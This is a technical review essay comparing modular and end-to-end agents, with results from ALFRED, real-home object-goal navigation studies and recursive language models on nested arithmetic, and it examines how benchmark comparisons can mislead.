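In *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following*, Corona, Fried and colleagues (2020) used ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent follows written instructions in simulated homes. A controller splits an instruction into segments and labels each with one of eight sub-goals, such as going somewhere, picking something up or cleaning it. The module for that sub-goal then controls the agent until it signals that it has finished. The controller produced exactly the right sequence of sub-goals for 96% of validation instructions, so choosing the sequence was not the difficulty here.

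Each module started as a copy of the monolithic agent and was then trained further on its own sub-goal. The table shows how often the agents completed each sub-goal in rooms with new layouts, furniture and objects. Agents received less credit if they took a longer route than the one in the demonstration.

| Sub-goal | Monolithic | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28% | 67% |
| Toggle | 42% | 73% |
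| Slice | 25% | 39% |
| Put down | 48% | 55% |
| Cool | 90% | 94% |
| Pick up | 25% | 28% |
| Heat | 89% | 85% |
| Go to | 23% | 14% |
| Average in unseen rooms | 46% | 57% |
| Average in familiar rooms | 69% | 68% |

The two agents tied in familiar rooms, but the modular one led by 11 points in unseen rooms, as one would expect if specialisation helps with new surroundings. However, most of that lead comes from cleaning and toggling, and without them the averages in unseen rooms would be 50% and 52.5%. The modular agent also had more weights and more training.

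On complete tasks in unseen rooms, the lead disappeared. The monolithic agent completed 7.1% of the sub-goals and the modular agent 7.0%. This seems odd, because a steady lead should grow over several steps. An agent with a 57% success rate at each step would finish 10.6% of four-step tasks, while one with a 46% success rate would finish only 4.5%.

Part of the explanation is that the average gives cleaning as much weight as walking. Few tasks involve cleaning, but almost all involve walking, usually more than once, and walking was the modular agent's weakest sub-goal. An average over domains can hide the domain that matters in the same way. One task might be to walk to a mug, pick it up, walk to a table and put it down. Multiplying the table's percentages for these four steps gives a success rate of 0.6% for the monolithic agent and 0.3% for the modular one. This estimate is rough, since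 the percentages also reflect the length of the route and the steps may not be independent.

Before testing each sub-goal, Corona and colleagues moved the agent along an expert's path to the point where that sub-goal began, so an agent about to clean a mug was already standing at the sink with the mug in its hand. In a complete task, the agent starts each step wherever its own mistakes have left it, which may be a position that no demonstration included. If it can't find the sink, even an excellent cleaning module won't help.

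Corona and colleagues also removed two kinds of task from training, to test new sequences of familiar sub-goals. On the sub-goals of tasks that involve moving two objects, the modular agent led 37% to 29% in familiar rooms and 24% to 13% in unseen ones. On complete tasks of the held-out kinds, both agents finished between 1% and 2% of sub-goals in familiar rooms and none in unseen rooms. Because both agents performed so poorly, these results show little about which design would recombine steps better if both could walk reliably.

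### From simulated homes to real ones

In object-goal navigation, a robot has to find an object, such as a couch, in an unfamiliar home. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three systems on the same robot in six real homes, with 60 searches per system. The modular system, from *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020), learned where to look. The classical system was identical except that it always explored the nearest unexplored area. The third was an end-to-end policy, the monolithic design in robotics, in which one network turns camera images directly into movements.

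| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| Classical exploration | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, as reported | 77% | 23% |
| End-to-end, the version used in the homes | 48% | 23% |

The reported fall in the end-to-end approach's success rate, from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, compares two different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end versions and tried each in one real home. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten searches there. They chose the version that did best in that home, with 30%, which had scored 48% in simulation. Its success rate therefore fell by 25 points rather than 54. The end-to-end approach still did far worse than the modular one in the real homes, even though choosing the version by its real-world result favoured it. The modular system's lead over the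 classical one is less certain, at 54 successes to 48.

The modular system transferred well because its exploration module, which learned in simulation, receives a map instead of camera images. A recognition module labels the objects in each image, and the system uses depth measurements to place them on this map, which shows the home from above. Each square of the map is 5 centimetres wide and records only whether it contains an obstacle, whether the robot has explored it and which kinds of object are there. The exploration module uses the map to choose where to search, and a planner works out the movements. A simulated couch and a real one look quite different in camera images, but both appear on the map as squares marked "couch", so the exploration module receives no information about texture, lighting or the flaws of simulated images.

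The end-to-end policy received colour and depth images as well as object labels, so it could learn to depend on details that exist only in simulation. To measure how much simulated and real images differ, Gervet and colleagues tested a recognition model trained on simulated images. It scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A navigation policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row from such images, so its errors accumulate.

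The modular system's recognition module had trained on real photographs, so it wasn't working in an unseen domain. Being able to train each module on whatever data suit it is an advantage of modules, but the 90% doesn't measure how well a system with no real-world training performs in real homes. Gervet and colleagues also didn't test an end-to-end policy that received only the labelled images. Such a policy might have transferred well too, in which case the simplified input would explain the success, not the division into modules.

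A map also passes on errors in the data used to build it. Five of the modular system's six failures in real homes came from depth sensor errors, such as noise that made an open door look blocked. *CompassNav* (2025) adds that errors in the robot's estimate of its position damage the map in the same way.

### End-to-end policies catch up

Two years later, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *PoliFormer* that an end-to-end policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 15 of 18 searches (83%) with one robot and 12 of 15 (80%) with another in real homes. An earlier end-to-end policy had succeeded in only 27% of searches with the second robot. The homes and targets differ from those of Gervet and colleagues and the samples are small, so these rates are not directly comparable with the modular system's 90%. But they make it hard to argue that end-to-end policies cannot transfer from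 simulation to real homes.

The variety of training houses seems to be part of the reason. Zeng and colleagues used 150,000 computer-generated houses to train the first robot. *SPOC* (2023), which describes an earlier policy trained on the same kind of house, isolated the effect of variety by keeping the number of training examples at 100,000 while changing the number of houses. Success in simulation rose from 43.5% with 100 houses to 57.0% with 10,000.

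The other part looks rather like a module. Zeng and colleagues used an image encoder pretrained on ordinary images and kept its weights frozen, which they consider important for transfer. Training in simulation therefore can't adapt the encoder to the quirks of simulated images. Adding an actual module, a separate object detector, raised SPOC's success in real homes from 50.0% to 83.3%. The detector helped PoliFormer, the stronger policy, much less, raising its success from 83.3% to 88.9%, a difference of one search in 18.

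*NavDP* (2025) reports an end-to-end policy that learned entirely from simulated journeys and then controlled four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots. However, *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) still lists the need for large-scale data and poor transfer from simulation as the main drawbacks of end-to-end methods.

In simulation, the best results now come from end-to-end models built on large vision-language models. One of these, *VLingNav* (2026), found its target in 79.1% of searches on a common benchmark, compared with 59.6% for ApexNav, a modular system. On a newer version of the benchmark, the figures were 83.0% and 76.2%. These comparisons are biased towards the end-to-end model, whereas that of Gervet and colleagues was biased towards the modular one. VLingNav trained on 2.9 million navigation examples, while modular systems typically use pretrained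 models without any navigation training, according to *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The same paper notes that errors tend to accumulate from module to module in complex scenes.

Many recent systems are hybrids, in which a large model makes occasional decisions and a small, fast controller carries them out. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the decision-making half of one such system and tested it on 500 searches for a particular object, of which 373 failed. In 41% of the failures, the target had appeared only briefly, in camera frames that the system skipped to save time. Skipping frames therefore removed evidence the model needed, while the map used by Gervet and colleagues removed details that would have misled the next module. When Zhu and colleagues had the model review the skipped frames, this kind of failure fell by 11.6%.

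### Isolation without specialised weights

In most of these systems, each module has its own weights and also receives only part of the information, so it's hard to tell which of the two helps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested the effect of restricting information on its own. Language models usually solve a long problem by writing every step in one growing text, all of which they can consult at each point. A recursive model instead opens an empty context for each sub-problem, solves it and returns only the answer. The same weights handle every sub-problem, so no part of the model specialises.

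The test problems were nested sums such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit of each result kept. The recursive model opens a context for square(double(2)), and within it another for double(2). The inner context returns 4, squaring gives 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 gives 7. Yang and colleagues trained two small networks with the same design on the same worked solutions, one with the full text and one with only the current sub-problem. Training solutions were at most 595 tokens long, and the test included much longer ones.

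| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Within the training range, the two models were equally good. Beyond it, the full-text model's accuracy fell quickly, and from about 1.5 times the limit it was close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit. The recursive model kept working because a long problem consists mostly of short sub-problems like those it has already solved. Its accuracy fell to 76% on the longest problems, where some of the sub-problems were themselves longer than any in training.

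The theory explains both halves of this result. Yang and colleagues proved that a model with the full text can imitate the recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in size. Given enough data, the full-text model should do about as well on familiar kinds of problem, and it did. But the full text also contains irrelevant patterns that happen to predict the answer in training, as colour did in the red cylinder example, and a simple pattern can be easier to learn than the actual calculation.

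To check that this was happening, Yang and colleagues planted such patterns. In one version, the final answer in training always matched a number returned by a much earlier step, but in testing it no longer did. Across six versions, the model with the full text solved 0.3% to 14.7% of the altered problems, and its answer followed the planted pattern 70% to 99% of the time. The recursive model solved 86.0% to 99.7%. By design, the recursive model had no access to the planted patterns, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often such patterns occur in real text.

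Corona and colleagues' household agent is nearly the reverse case. Its modules had specialised weights but little isolation, since each had access to the whole instruction and received the internal state of the module before it. That may be one reason specialisation helped it so little on complete tasks, though nobody has tested an isolated version.

Solving sub-problems in isolation works only if each one contains everything needed to solve it. Arithmetic meets this requirement, because the square of 4 doesn't depend on the sum around it. But a clause in a contract may depend on a definition forty pages earlier, and a model that receives only the clause would have no indication that the definition is missing. Yang and colleagues' guarantee applies only to tasks that meet the isolation requirement, and only to sub-problems that appeared in training.
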